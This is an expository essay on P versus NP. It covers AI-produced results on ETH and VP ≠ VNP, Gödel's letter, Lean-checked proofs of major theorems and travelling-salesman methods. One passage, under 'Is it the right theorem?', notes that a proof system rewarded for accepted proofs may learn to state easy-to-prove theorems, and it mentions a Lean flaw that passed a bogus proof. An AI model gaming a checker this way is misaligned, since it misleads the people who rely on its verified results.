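Each level of this recursion squares K, the number of tables it can handle, and multiplies the exponent per shared bit by about 1/√2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√log K. This is why the running time contains a square root and why the saving grows so slowly.

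### Why software did not get faster

Assuming a hidden constant of 1 and base-2 logarithms, the new formula gives about 2^967,000 steps for a million variables, compared with 2^1,000,000 for trying every assignment. The older 1.307^n algorithms take about 2^386,000 steps, so they are much faster at this size. The new algorithms become faster only at around 2^560 variables. An algorithm that took n² steps would need only about 2^40 steps for a million variables. The new algorithms are therefore far from proving P = NP.

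The constants are much worse than 1. For general 3-SAT, Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's bound beats the best earlier algorithms only above about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables. By improving the details, he lowers this threshold to about 2^(8.6 × 10^9), a number with 2.6 billion digits. OpenAI's main algorithm tries every assignment when there are fewer than about 2^(1.09 × 10^10) variables. Majdoddin also proves that, in his model of the running time, no algorithm with the same grid-like design as Anthropic's can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, even with better constants.

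The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* quotes OpenAI as saying that practical improvements "will require significant further research". I think even that is a little too optimistic about these particular algorithms, because they improve the worst-case guarantee, while practical solvers succeed by exploiting the structure of particular formulas. I would be more optimistic about a new idea for much smaller formulas.

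Even in theory, the new algorithms don't speed up every other NP problem. Computational Complexity points out that they don't help with subset sum, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables. A formula that adds up n weights of about n binary digits each needs roughly n² variables, so even a slightly subexponential 3-SAT algorithm takes far more than the 2^(n/2) steps of the older method.

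Even a much smaller increase in the number of variables can be too much. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers problems in which the chosen points of a network must form one connected piece. A natural formula for such a problem has about n log n variables. The new algorithms divide the exponent by only about √log n / log log n, which doesn't make up for the extra factor of log n.

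The refutation did open the way to faster algorithms for some other problems. In Cluster Editing, the task is to add or remove at most k links in a network so that it splits into separate groups whose members are all linked to each other. Researchers had conjectured that the running time could grow more slowly than exponentially in k, but others had ruled this out by assuming ETH. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) shows how to convert any algorithm for 3-SAT into one for Cluster Editing, and so proves the original conjecture.

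Most of the older results need only small changes. Brunner and colleagues replace ETH with a weaker hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because n / √log n eventually exceeds n^c for every such c. Under the weaker hypothesis, many of the old limits still hold with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent.

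### Determinants, permanents and VP ≠ VNP

A month later, the same two companies proved a contrasting result, about what fast methods can't do. It concerns two ways of calculating a number from a square table. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, each product contains one entry from every row and column. The determinant subtracts half of the products and adds the rest, while the permanent adds them all. A 13-by-13 table has more than six billion such products.

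Subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change the determinant, so a computer can turn most of the entries into zeros before multiplying anything. This shortcut takes about n³ steps for an n-by-n table. It doesn't work for the permanent, because subtracting rows can change it. The table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has determinant 4 − 6 = −2 and permanent 4 + 6 = 10. If we subtract three times the first row from the second, the rows become (1, 2) and (0, −2). The determinant is still −2, but the permanent has changed from 10 to −2.

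In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. He defined VP, roughly, as the class of polynomials that a computer can evaluate with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. VNP also includes certain enormous sums of easily computed terms, such as the permanent. The conjecture implies that the permanent cannot be evaluated with so few operations.

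Progress had been slow. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* listed a new lower bound of order n⁴/log n for computing the permanent with arithmetic formulas, a more restricted model that can't reuse intermediate results. Proving Valiant's conjecture requires a bound that grows faster than every polynomial, even when a calculation can reuse its results.

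On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of the full conjecture, with a formal version in Lean. kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* describes Anthropic's proof, whose formal version is about 73,000 lines long. The proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial. It also gives a similar result for a polynomial based on round trips through a network, which holds in every field, meaning every number system with the usual rules for addition, multiplication and division. In fields where 1 + 1 = 0, the permanent is easy to compute because plus and minus are the same. The bounds apply even to calculations that only approximate these polynomials. Three independently written programs have checked the proof, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy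 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

This doesn't prove P ≠ NP, because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply. They can also compare numbers, read individual digits and choose their next step based on the results. Counting solutions also differs from deciding whether one exists. Suppose the rows of a table are workers, the columns are jobs, and an entry is 1 if the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise. The permanent is then the number of ways to give every worker a different job, but a polynomial-time algorithm can determine whether there is at least one way without counting them.

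The known implication runs in the opposite direction. In 2000 Peter Bürgisser showed that if VP equalled VNP over the complex numbers, and a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis were true, then every NP problem would have polynomial-size circuits, which would be very close to P = NP. So most people who expected P ≠ NP also expected Valiant's conjecture to be true, and its proof rules out one way they could have been wrong.

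### Which answer, and how soon?

The October result made some people take P = NP more seriously. Ryan Williams, now at MIT, told AFP in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he had long been a prominent sceptic about ETH. According to a summary by Claude, quoted in Twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough*, Williams said that computer scientists should now give more weight to the possibility that P = NP, while Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that P probably still doesn't equal NP. The summary is thin evidence for what either man thinks, but the view attributed to Williams is reasonable after such a surprise.

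The refutation supports only a small shift toward P = NP, like Aaronson's. The new bound is far closer to 2^n than to polynomial time, and the algorithms are consistent with a hypothesis that still implies P ≠ NP.

Aaronson's expectations about when a proof will arrive changed much more. Root.cz reports that after the November results, he wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off. It adds that many of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are many-dimensional tables of numbers. Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm also works with networks of tensors. If the same mathematics produces faster algorithms for some problems and proofs that none exist for others, it could be a real advance in understanding computation, though a method that works for polynomials may still fail for ordinary programs. In RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років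 пошуків*, Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford says that the proofs could bring researchers closer to settling P versus NP, but that settling it would probably need new approaches as well.

Fortnow, who agrees with Aaronson that P ≠ NP, expects no proof in his lifetime. He explained why in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026). A fast algorithm for an NP problem doesn't have to search for anything or make sense to us. He borrows an example from Gasarch about deciding whether a network contains a group of k mutual friends. We might compute the network's eigenvalues, a list of numbers that describes its structure, and answer "yes" if two of them in prime-numbered positions differ by more than 1/k. This method doesn't work, but a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule it out, along with infinitely many others.

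One reader objected that Alan Turing also ruled out infinitely many programs, in a short proof that no program can always tell whether another will stop. He constructed a case on which any proposed program gives the wrong answer. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed in 1975 why this method alone can't settle P versus NP. Arguments that rely only on running other programs and contradicting them would still work if every program could consult the same extra source of answers, but P equals NP with some such sources and not with others. The reader is right that infinitely many algorithms are no obstacle in themselves, though the known way of dealing with them all isn't enough, as Fortnow says.

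Later results have weakened some of Fortnow's other reasons. In June he said that attempts to understand polynomial time through circuits and algebraic geometry had got bogged down, but in November the proofs of VP ≠ VNP were a major advance on that kind of problem. He also complained that he couldn't get an AI to produce a complete Lean proof of even a trivial fact about P. By the end of October, OpenAI had a Lean proof that refuted ETH. In December, after both results, he still predicted that there would be no proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine".

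I trust that prediction less than his account of the difficulty. AI systems have just proved one result that experts considered out of reach, and "in my lifetime" is a long time at the current pace. But nobody has published a way to get from arithmetic circuits to ordinary programs. In June Fortnow suggested starting with something much easier, such as proving that no algorithm solves SAT in only about n² steps.

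## Mathematical proof: from Gödel's letter to machine-found theorems

In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel thought it entirely possible that a machine could find mathematical proofs in about n² steps. Nobody has ruled out that a program could solve SAT that fast. Von Neumann died the following February, and the letter stayed among his papers until 1988, when the editors of Gödel's works learned of it. The theory of NP-completeness was by then seventeen years old. According to *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory* (Urquhart, 2014), Gödel's question can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP.

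### A machine for yes-or-no questions

Gödel (1956) imagined a machine that takes a formula F and a number n and decides whether F has a proof n symbols long. Such a machine is easy to design, because it can try every string of n symbols. He wanted to know how fast the best one could be. For each n, let φ(n) be the number of steps the best machine needs on the formula that takes it longest. Gödel said that φ(n) must be at least k × n for some constant k, and Samuel Buss presented a proof of this in 1992. Gödel thought that if φ(n) grew only as fast as k × n, or even k × n², the consequences would be of the greatest importance, because a machine could then do all of a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions. The mathematician would choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem.

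In a footnote he made one exception, that someone would still have to set up the axioms. People would also have to choose which questions to ask and which definitions to use in them, because those choices are not yes-or-no questions either.

Gödel had two reasons for thinking that such a machine might exist: k × n seemed to be the only lower limit he could get by extending the known proofs about what machines can't do, and mathematicians had found equally large shortcuts before. If proofs use fifty different symbols, there are N = 50^n strings of length n, which for n = 100 is about 8 × 10^169. The base-2 logarithm of N grows in proportion to n, and for n = 100 it is only 564. So a machine that took k × n steps would reduce the work from N trials to about log N steps.

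His example of such a shortcut comes from number theory. Suppose we want to know whether any square number leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by the prime 103. We could check by squaring every number up to 51. But a theorem called quadratic reciprocity shows that the answer is yes exactly when some square leaves the same remainder as 103 when divided by 5. That remainder is 3, and squares divided by 5 leave only 0, 1 or 4, so the answer is no. For a 50-digit prime, repeating this trick takes a few hundred steps at most, while testing every candidate could take about 10^49 steps. Gödel also wondered whether there was a similar shortcut for recognising primes. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time method for this.

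These are fairly weak reasons. The shortcut for remainders comes from a special theorem about remainders, and there is no obvious reason to expect a shortcut for proofs in general. Gödel couldn't have known in 1956 how general his problem was. The statement that some selection of crates weighs 180 kilograms has a short proof exactly when there is such a selection, since listing the crates and adding up their weights is enough to prove it. The same is true of every other problem in NP. Finding proofs of limited length is therefore NP-complete, as long as n counts towards the length of the input, and φ(n) is polynomial only if P = NP. Gödel was hoping for more than P = NP, which would be true even if the best machine needed n^50 steps.

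### When the search finds nothing

Twenty years before the letter, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had proved that no program can determine, for every formula, whether it has a proof. Gödel's machine is consistent with that result because it looks only for proofs up to n symbols long. There are finitely many strings that short, so the machine can try them all and stop. Without a limit, a search stops only if a proof exists. No program can calculate a long enough limit from each formula, because we could then determine whether any formula has a proof by trying every string up to its limit, which Church and Turing showed to be impossible.

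Some short statements have proofs, but only extremely long ones. Gödel's methods can turn the sentence "this sentence has no proof shorter than 10^100 symbols" into a statement about whole numbers. If the statement had such a proof, it would be false, so it must be true as long as the axioms prove only true statements. It can also be proved, by checking that no string shorter than 10^100 symbols is a proof of it, but that proof would not fit in the observable universe. If Gödel's machine searched for proofs of up to a billion symbols, it would find none.

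So a failed search shows only that no proof of that length exists, which is why a failed packing in Wigderson's suitcase example doesn't show that the claim is false. The first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished in August 2026, would fill about 260,000 pages at 50 lines to a page, whereas Wigderson guessed 20,000. A much shorter formal proof may well exist, but nobody knows whether any fits into 20,000 pages. If none does, suitcases built for that limit won't fit into the boot, even though the theorem is true.

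To show that a statement is false, the machine would have to find a proof of its negation. For some statements, both searches fail however large n is. One example is the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, which the usual axioms neither prove nor refute.

### How a computer checks a proof

Gödel's machine would need proofs in which every step follows a fixed rule, and mathematicians rarely write those. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking.

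In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and were "99%" sure of it. So Hales started a project in 2003 to have a computer check the proof, and finished it in 2014.

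Most such work now uses Lean. A user states a theorem as a goal, and each step replaces the goal with a simpler one until nothing is left to prove. Suppose the theorem is that the square of an even number is even. An even number n is k + k for some whole number k, so the goal is to find a whole number whose double is n × n. Someone proposes k × n. Lean then checks that k × n + k × n equals (k + k) × n, which is the distributive law, and that this equals n × n, because k + k is n. The only idea in the proof is the choice of k × n, and Lean's check doesn't depend on where that choice came from.

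A large part of Lean translates what the user writes, including abbreviations and automatic steps, into a minimal logical language. A much smaller part, the kernel, checks the result step by step. Only the kernel has to be right, because any translation mistake would produce a proof that the kernel rejects or a theorem that differs visibly from the one intended. Users can leave gaps in a proof. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, closes the goal "2 = 2" by typing "sorry", a placeholder that works for any goal, true or false. For this reason, the Lean community, in *Did you prove it?*, asks anyone with a new theorem to confirm that the whole project compiles and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms.

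Formal proofs are much longer than ordinary ones. The ratio of their lengths is called the de Bruijn factor. Fortnow suspects in Computational Complexity (2026) that this factor is very large in his field, which would explain why few of its theorems had been formalised. Until recently, people had to write nearly all of the extra text by hand.

### How machines look for proofs

Trying every string is hopeless even for the theorem about even numbers. Current systems instead use a language model to propose steps or whole arguments and a checker to reject the wrong ones.

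According to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), researchers translated about 80 million mathematical statements into Lean and trained Google DeepMind's AlphaProof to prove them by reinforcement learning, in which successful attempts make similar moves more likely in future. For a hard problem, AlphaProof also generates millions of variants and trains on them to learn a strategy for the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it solved four of the six problems, including one that only five of the 609 contestants had solved. It was slow, partly because it had to prove from scratch any theorem missing from Lean's library.

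Like Levin's universal search, AlphaProof guesses and checks, but its guesses improve with training. Most of them can be wrong without causing harm because Lean checks each proof. After a German prize for proving Fermat's Last Theorem was announced in 1908, people sent in 621 wrong proofs within a year, and mathematicians had to read them. Lean uses only some computing time to reject a wrong proof.

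By 2026 researchers were using such systems on open questions. The Brief (2026) summarises work in which an agent combining a language model with Lean solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős and proved 44 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, for a few hundred dollars each. General-purpose models can also formalise parts of an argument while developing it in ordinary language. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, its model Claude seems to use partial Lean proofs to test its ideas, much as it would use a numerical simulation.

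### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

Fermat's Last Theorem already had a trusted proof. Wiles presented his argument in 1993, reviewers found a serious gap two months later, and he needed about a year to repair it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a project since 2024, with a five-year grant, to formalise the proof in Lean.

In August 2026, Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, had dozens of Claude agents formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines, more than five times as many as in Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean. The agents followed a simplified published version of Wiles's proof, and Peng's only mathematical contribution was occasional remarks about which parts to do first.

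Earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together properly. The successful run used a platform that kept a map of theorem statements and the links between them. Agents could look up which theorem to try next and search for results that others had already proved. The final proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic says that most of the code isn't yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. Buzzard says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

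In October the company Axiom Math finished a larger project, formalizing the theorem that lists every finite simple group. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof took about a hundred mathematicians roughly 15,000 pages, spread over more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days, almost 2,900 lines for each original page. The staff gave the agents an initial plan for the proof, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have published with the code in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

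The work uncovered many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints or missing conditions, but 34 were serious enough to need separate treatment. The worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main steps. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) traces it to a 1986 proof that relied on a claim that is false for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom repaired the argument with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, by proving a new theorem that builds on Solomon's work from 1976. Experts had accepted the false step for forty years, so although a formal proof is easy to check, a proof in an ordinary journal article may not be.

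### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line in the complex plane. The positions of these zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. Unlike the theorems above, his conjecture had no accepted proof for a machine to translate.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that he and Claude had worked on it for about six weeks. Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches, while Claude proposed and developed the arguments and took on more of the work over time. In a note quoted by Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

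He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, and other people confirmed that it was correct in about a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the files and got the same result. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the exported proof. One checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

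Finding the proof took six weeks and checking it took half an hour. That difference is large, but much smaller than the difference between adding up a hundred crates and trying every selection of them.

### Solving without P = NP

None of these systems is the machine Gödel had in mind, because none is guaranteed to find a proof of a given length in any particular time. They still solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis and the proof of VP ≠ VNP, both in the same two months, are further examples. These systems would work just as well if P ≠ NP, so machines' ability to solve mathematical problems in practice doesn't depend on whether P = NP.

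A proof of P = NP might not even have helped. If a line of Lean has about 50 characters, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 850 million. Suppose we had a computer that ran a trillion steps a second and a method that found any proof of n symbols in n² steps. It would need about eight days. With n³ steps it would need about 20 million years, so even a cubic algorithm for an NP-complete problem, which would be a sensation, could have been far slower than Claude and Alpöge. (The comparison is rough, since Lean fills in many details that a complete proof would have to spell out, and a shorter proof may exist.)

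The work on Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups is weaker evidence that machines can find proofs, because the agents had published proofs to follow, which helped them greatly. Translating those proofs into Lean still required finding tens of thousands of smaller proofs that nobody had written down, and repairing the Unbalanced Group Theorem required a new result, though experts helped.

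Finding the arguments was a large part of what people meant by solving the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude did much of it. By Alpöge's account, which is the main evidence for who did what, Claude made technical advances that went beyond his own command of the mathematics. A sceptic could also argue that Alpöge made the decisive choice when he picked an approach, and perhaps he did. But many mathematicians had picked approaches over 167 years and had been unable to carry them through.

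### Problems that machines don't solve

If Gödel's machine found no proof of length n, we would know that none existed. We learn very little when a language model finds nothing, because it might have missed a one-page proof. The Riemann hypothesis was proved three months after Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported in August 2026 that Claude had been unable to prove it but had made progress on a related problem about primes.

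That failure became public mainly because it came with a success. Companies have good reasons to announce the theorems their models prove and few to list failed attempts, so outsiders can't work out a success rate. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, but we can't tell how hard the problems were for the model without knowing how many others it tried and gave up on.

People also tend to choose problems they have some hope of solving. OpenAI proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined by building on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The other half of that Millennium Prize problem is to show that the theory allows no massless particles. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says that this half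 has no comparable work to build on, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". Such guesses have turned out wrong this year, but his reason is a good one. Solving problems that people have prepared for decades doesn't show that machines can solve all problems, and some true statements, like the one about 10^100 symbols, will be too hard for any machine.

### Is it the right theorem?

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the intended theorem. Suppose someone formalises Fermat's Last Theorem and forgets to require that the numbers are positive. The statement is now false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, so no search will find a proof. It is worse to accidentally add a condition that no numbers satisfy, such as an exponent both above and below 2, because the statement becomes trivially true. Lean would then accept a proof of a line or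 two under the name "Fermat's Last Theorem".

Testa (2026) writes in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2* that AI systems make such mistakes more often than people do because they are less aware of what a definition is for. A system rewarded for accepted proofs may also learn to produce statements that are easy to prove. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard therefore asks four questions about any such proof: whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. He notes that nobody had yet systematically asked these questions about OpenAI's 722 papers. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, and OpenAI has retracted three of those without it because of a sign error.

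The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does well on all four. Its formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it long before Alpöge's proof. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there, and the statement excludes that point as a precaution. Anyone who knows some number theory can read the statement and decide whether it correctly expresses the hypothesis. Two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's files prove exactly this statement.

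Lean itself is probably a smaller risk, though Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a since-fixed flaw that made Lean mark a bogus proof as checked. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to occur in another written in a different language. Formal proofs show that two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is consistent.

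For newer or more complicated subjects, getting the statement right can be a research problem. In the Yang–Mills case, OpenAI asked five physicists to confirm that its Lean code, about a million lines, corresponded to the actual problem. They were satisfied after about two weeks. They wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page proof in ordinary language.

Nobody fully understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis yet, including Alpöge. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard, quoted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026), was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation of the methods for other mathematicians. unwire.hk's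 *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved two days after the announcement. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians, which a proof checker cannot provide.

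## Delivery routes: when a good answer is enough

A correct proof settles a question, even if a shorter proof exists. But a delivery route that reaches every customer may still waste fuel, and the company would like to know how much. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a given set of stops. It is easy to check that a route is under a given length, but harder to check that no shorter route exists.

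### Under 1,000 miles, or the shortest?

The question "Is there a route under 1,000 miles?" is NP-complete. If someone proposes a route of 940 miles, we can check that it visits every stop and add up the legs. But a "yes" to "Is this the shortest route?" means that every other route is at least as long, and nobody knows of short evidence for this that works in every case. Most complexity theorists doubt that there is any, because it would also give short evidence for the "no" answers to every NP problem, such as a set of crates with no suitable selection.

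So logistics problems are easy to verify only in part. A manager can easily check that today's plan is 40 miles shorter than yesterday's, but not whether another 40 miles could be saved. Universal search has the same limitation. It can look for a route under 1,000 miles, but it can find the shortest route only if it is given that route's length in advance.

If P = NP, the difference would disappear. Suppose all distances are whole miles and the shortest route is at most 1,024 miles. We could use a fast program to check whether any route is 512 miles or less, then check 256 or 768 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Ten runs would give the exact length, and a "no" for one mile less would confirm it.

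### Thirty stops

Thirty stops can be visited in 30! orders, or about 2.65 × 10^32. Each round trip appears 60 times in that count, because it can start at any of the 30 stops and run in either direction. That leaves 29!/2, or about 4.4 × 10^30, distinct round trips. A computer that measured a trillion of them every second would need about 140 billion years to measure them all.

In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much faster method, which Richard Bellman found independently. Suppose a van has left the depot, visited stops A, B and C in some order, and arrived at D. The best way to finish the trip depends only on where the van is and which stops remain, so the program can keep the shortest of the six orders of A, B and C and discard the other five. It starts with small groups of stops and works up to larger ones, storing the shortest length for each group and last stop.

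This takes roughly n² × 2^n steps, which is about 10^12 for thirty stops. The computer that needed 140 billion years would finish in about a second, if it can store some 8 billion lengths. Sixty stops would still take it about 130 years.

Newspapers often overlook such methods. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998* quotes a Washington Post claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. It objects that this estimate assumes checking every route one by one. The Held–Karp method needs about two billion steps for 22 cities, which a laptop can do in seconds.

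### Proving that no shorter route exists

For larger problems, researchers use lower bounds, which are lengths that no route can be shorter than. Suppose there are six stops, three in each of two towns. Stops in the same town are one mile apart, and stops in different towns are ten miles apart. Every stop needs two legs, one in and one out. If that were the only rule, the shortest option would be to connect the stops in each town in a triangle, for a total of six miles. Six miles is therefore a lower bound, but the two triangles aren't a route, because the van never gets from one town to the other.

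So we add a rule that at least two legs must run between the towns. A round trip through six stops has six legs, so its length is at least 2 × 10 + 4 × 1 = 24 miles. A 24-mile route is easy to find, and we can tell that it is the shortest without comparing all 60 possible round trips.

Programs do the same with linear programming. They give every possible leg a value from 0 (unused) to 1 (used) and find the values that give the smallest total length while satisfying the rules so far. Allowing fractions makes this fast, but the result may not be a route. If it isn't, the program adds a rule that every real route satisfies but this result breaks, then solves again. When new rules stop helping, it splits the problem into routes that use a certain leg and routes that don't. It can discard either part once its lower bound reaches the length of the best known route. Researchers call this method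 branch and cut.

William Cook of the University of Waterloo and three colleagues used it to find the shortest walking tour of 49,687 pubs in the United Kingdom. According to the University of Waterloo's *UK49687*, Keld Helsgaun's program LKH found a tour of 63,739,687 metres early in the work. Almost all of the 250 years of computer time, spread over many processors, went into proving that no tour was even a metre shorter. After 50 of those years, the lower bound was 7.5 kilometres below the tour, or about 0.01%. Closing that gap took another 200 years and 557,271 subproblems.

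The team finished in March 2018 and offered 50,000 yen to the first person to find a shorter tour. A computer could check such a tour in moments. CVRPLib, an online library of routing problems for fleets of vans, accepts better routes after a check, but it accepts a claim that a route is optimal only with a citable reference for the method (*Updates*, 2026). It lists proven optimal solutions for 61 of the 100 problems in one popular set. Most of the other 39 best known solutions are probably optimal too, but nobody has proved it.

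The largest road-map problem solved to proven optimality is a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports that Helsgaun found the best tour within days of receiving the data in December 2024. Proving it was the shortest took until March 2025 and used about 44 years of computer time. The proof needed only 2,121 subproblems, far fewer than the smaller pub tour needed, and the researchers don't know how much of this was luck. In 2017 they had solved a larger problem, a tour of about 109,000 stars, with only seven and a half months of computer time. The number of stops is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, as is the number of variables in SAT.

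### Guarantees and practice

A delivery company may accept a route that is a hundredth of a percent longer than the shortest. In 1976 Nicos Christofides found a polynomial-time method whose route is never more than 50% longer than the shortest, and Anatoly Serdyukov found it independently. The guarantee holds only if distances are the same in both directions and going through a third stop never shortens a trip.

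The method starts with the shortest network of roads that connects all the stops. This network is no longer than the shortest round trip, because removing one leg from a round trip leaves a connected network. If some stops have an odd number of roads, a van can't drive each road exactly once and return to the depot. The method pairs up these stops, keeping the total distance between partners as short as possible, and adds a road between each pair. The added roads total at most half the length of the shortest round trip, because alternate legs of a round trip through only the odd stops give two ways to pair them, and the shorter pairing is at most half of that trip. The van can now drive every road once, and skipping stops it has already visited never makes the trip longer.

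Improving on this has been very hard. In 2020 Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan reduced the factor of 1.5 by about 10^-36. Other researchers have shown that if a polynomial-time method always came within 0.8% of the shortest route, under the same two conditions, P would equal NP.

Heuristics do far better on actual delivery routes. Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021), in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, tested one on 1,107 routes that Amazon vans had driven, taken from a collection that averages 148 stops per route. Their program removes three or four legs from a route, reconnects the pieces and keeps the change if the route gets shorter. When it finds no more improvements, it makes a random change and tries again. After one second per route on a laptop, its routes were on average 0.004% longer than optimal, and after 20 seconds all 1,107 were optimal.

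The researchers could tell because they had also run Concorde, a branch-and-cut program, which took an average of 142 seconds to find a shortest route and prove it was the shortest. The 50% guarantee doesn't apply to these routes, because travel times depend on direction. For a single van, a proof of P = NP would save a couple of minutes of computing at most.

A lower bound is also useful when we can't find the exact answer. For a tour of about two million stars, Cook and his colleagues have a route and a lower bound that differ by only 0.0024%. They don't know the shortest tour, but their route is at most about 0.0024% longer.

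### Routes by eye and routes by program

People are good at small routing problems if they can see a map. In *Human performance on the traveling salesman problem* (MacGregor and Ormerod, 1996), people planned routes on maps with 10 and 20 points. Their routes were close to the best known ones and much better than those of three well-known heuristics. On average they also beat more than 99.9% of random routes, but this is a weak test because random routes zigzag across the map. In *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, which used 10 to 120 points, the time people took grew roughly in proportion to the number of points.

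In a much larger study, 1,107 people drew more than 20 million routes in an online game. *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the routes were on average 6% longer than optimal for 10 cities and 11% longer for 24. Players took an average of 3.5 seconds for 10 cities and 8.7 seconds for 24. They had a time limit, received no feedback on length and earned rewards for the number of rounds they finished, so they could probably have done better with more care.

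Hardly anyone found the shortest route through 24 cities. But about 139 people tried each map, and the best route for each was on average only 0.3% longer than optimal. Because route lengths are easy to compare, a crowd of hurried players can produce an excellent route even if most of them draw mediocre ones.

Yan and colleagues also looked for programs that draw routes as people do. People's routes resembled each other more than they resembled routes made by simple rules, such as always going to the nearest unvisited city. Among programs that hadn't trained on human routes, the closest match was a neural network that learned from optimal routes, practised making its own routes shorter, and then drew 100 candidates and kept the shortest. Players spent the most time before their first move, which suggests that they planned ahead, but the match doesn't prove that people use a method similar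 to the network's.

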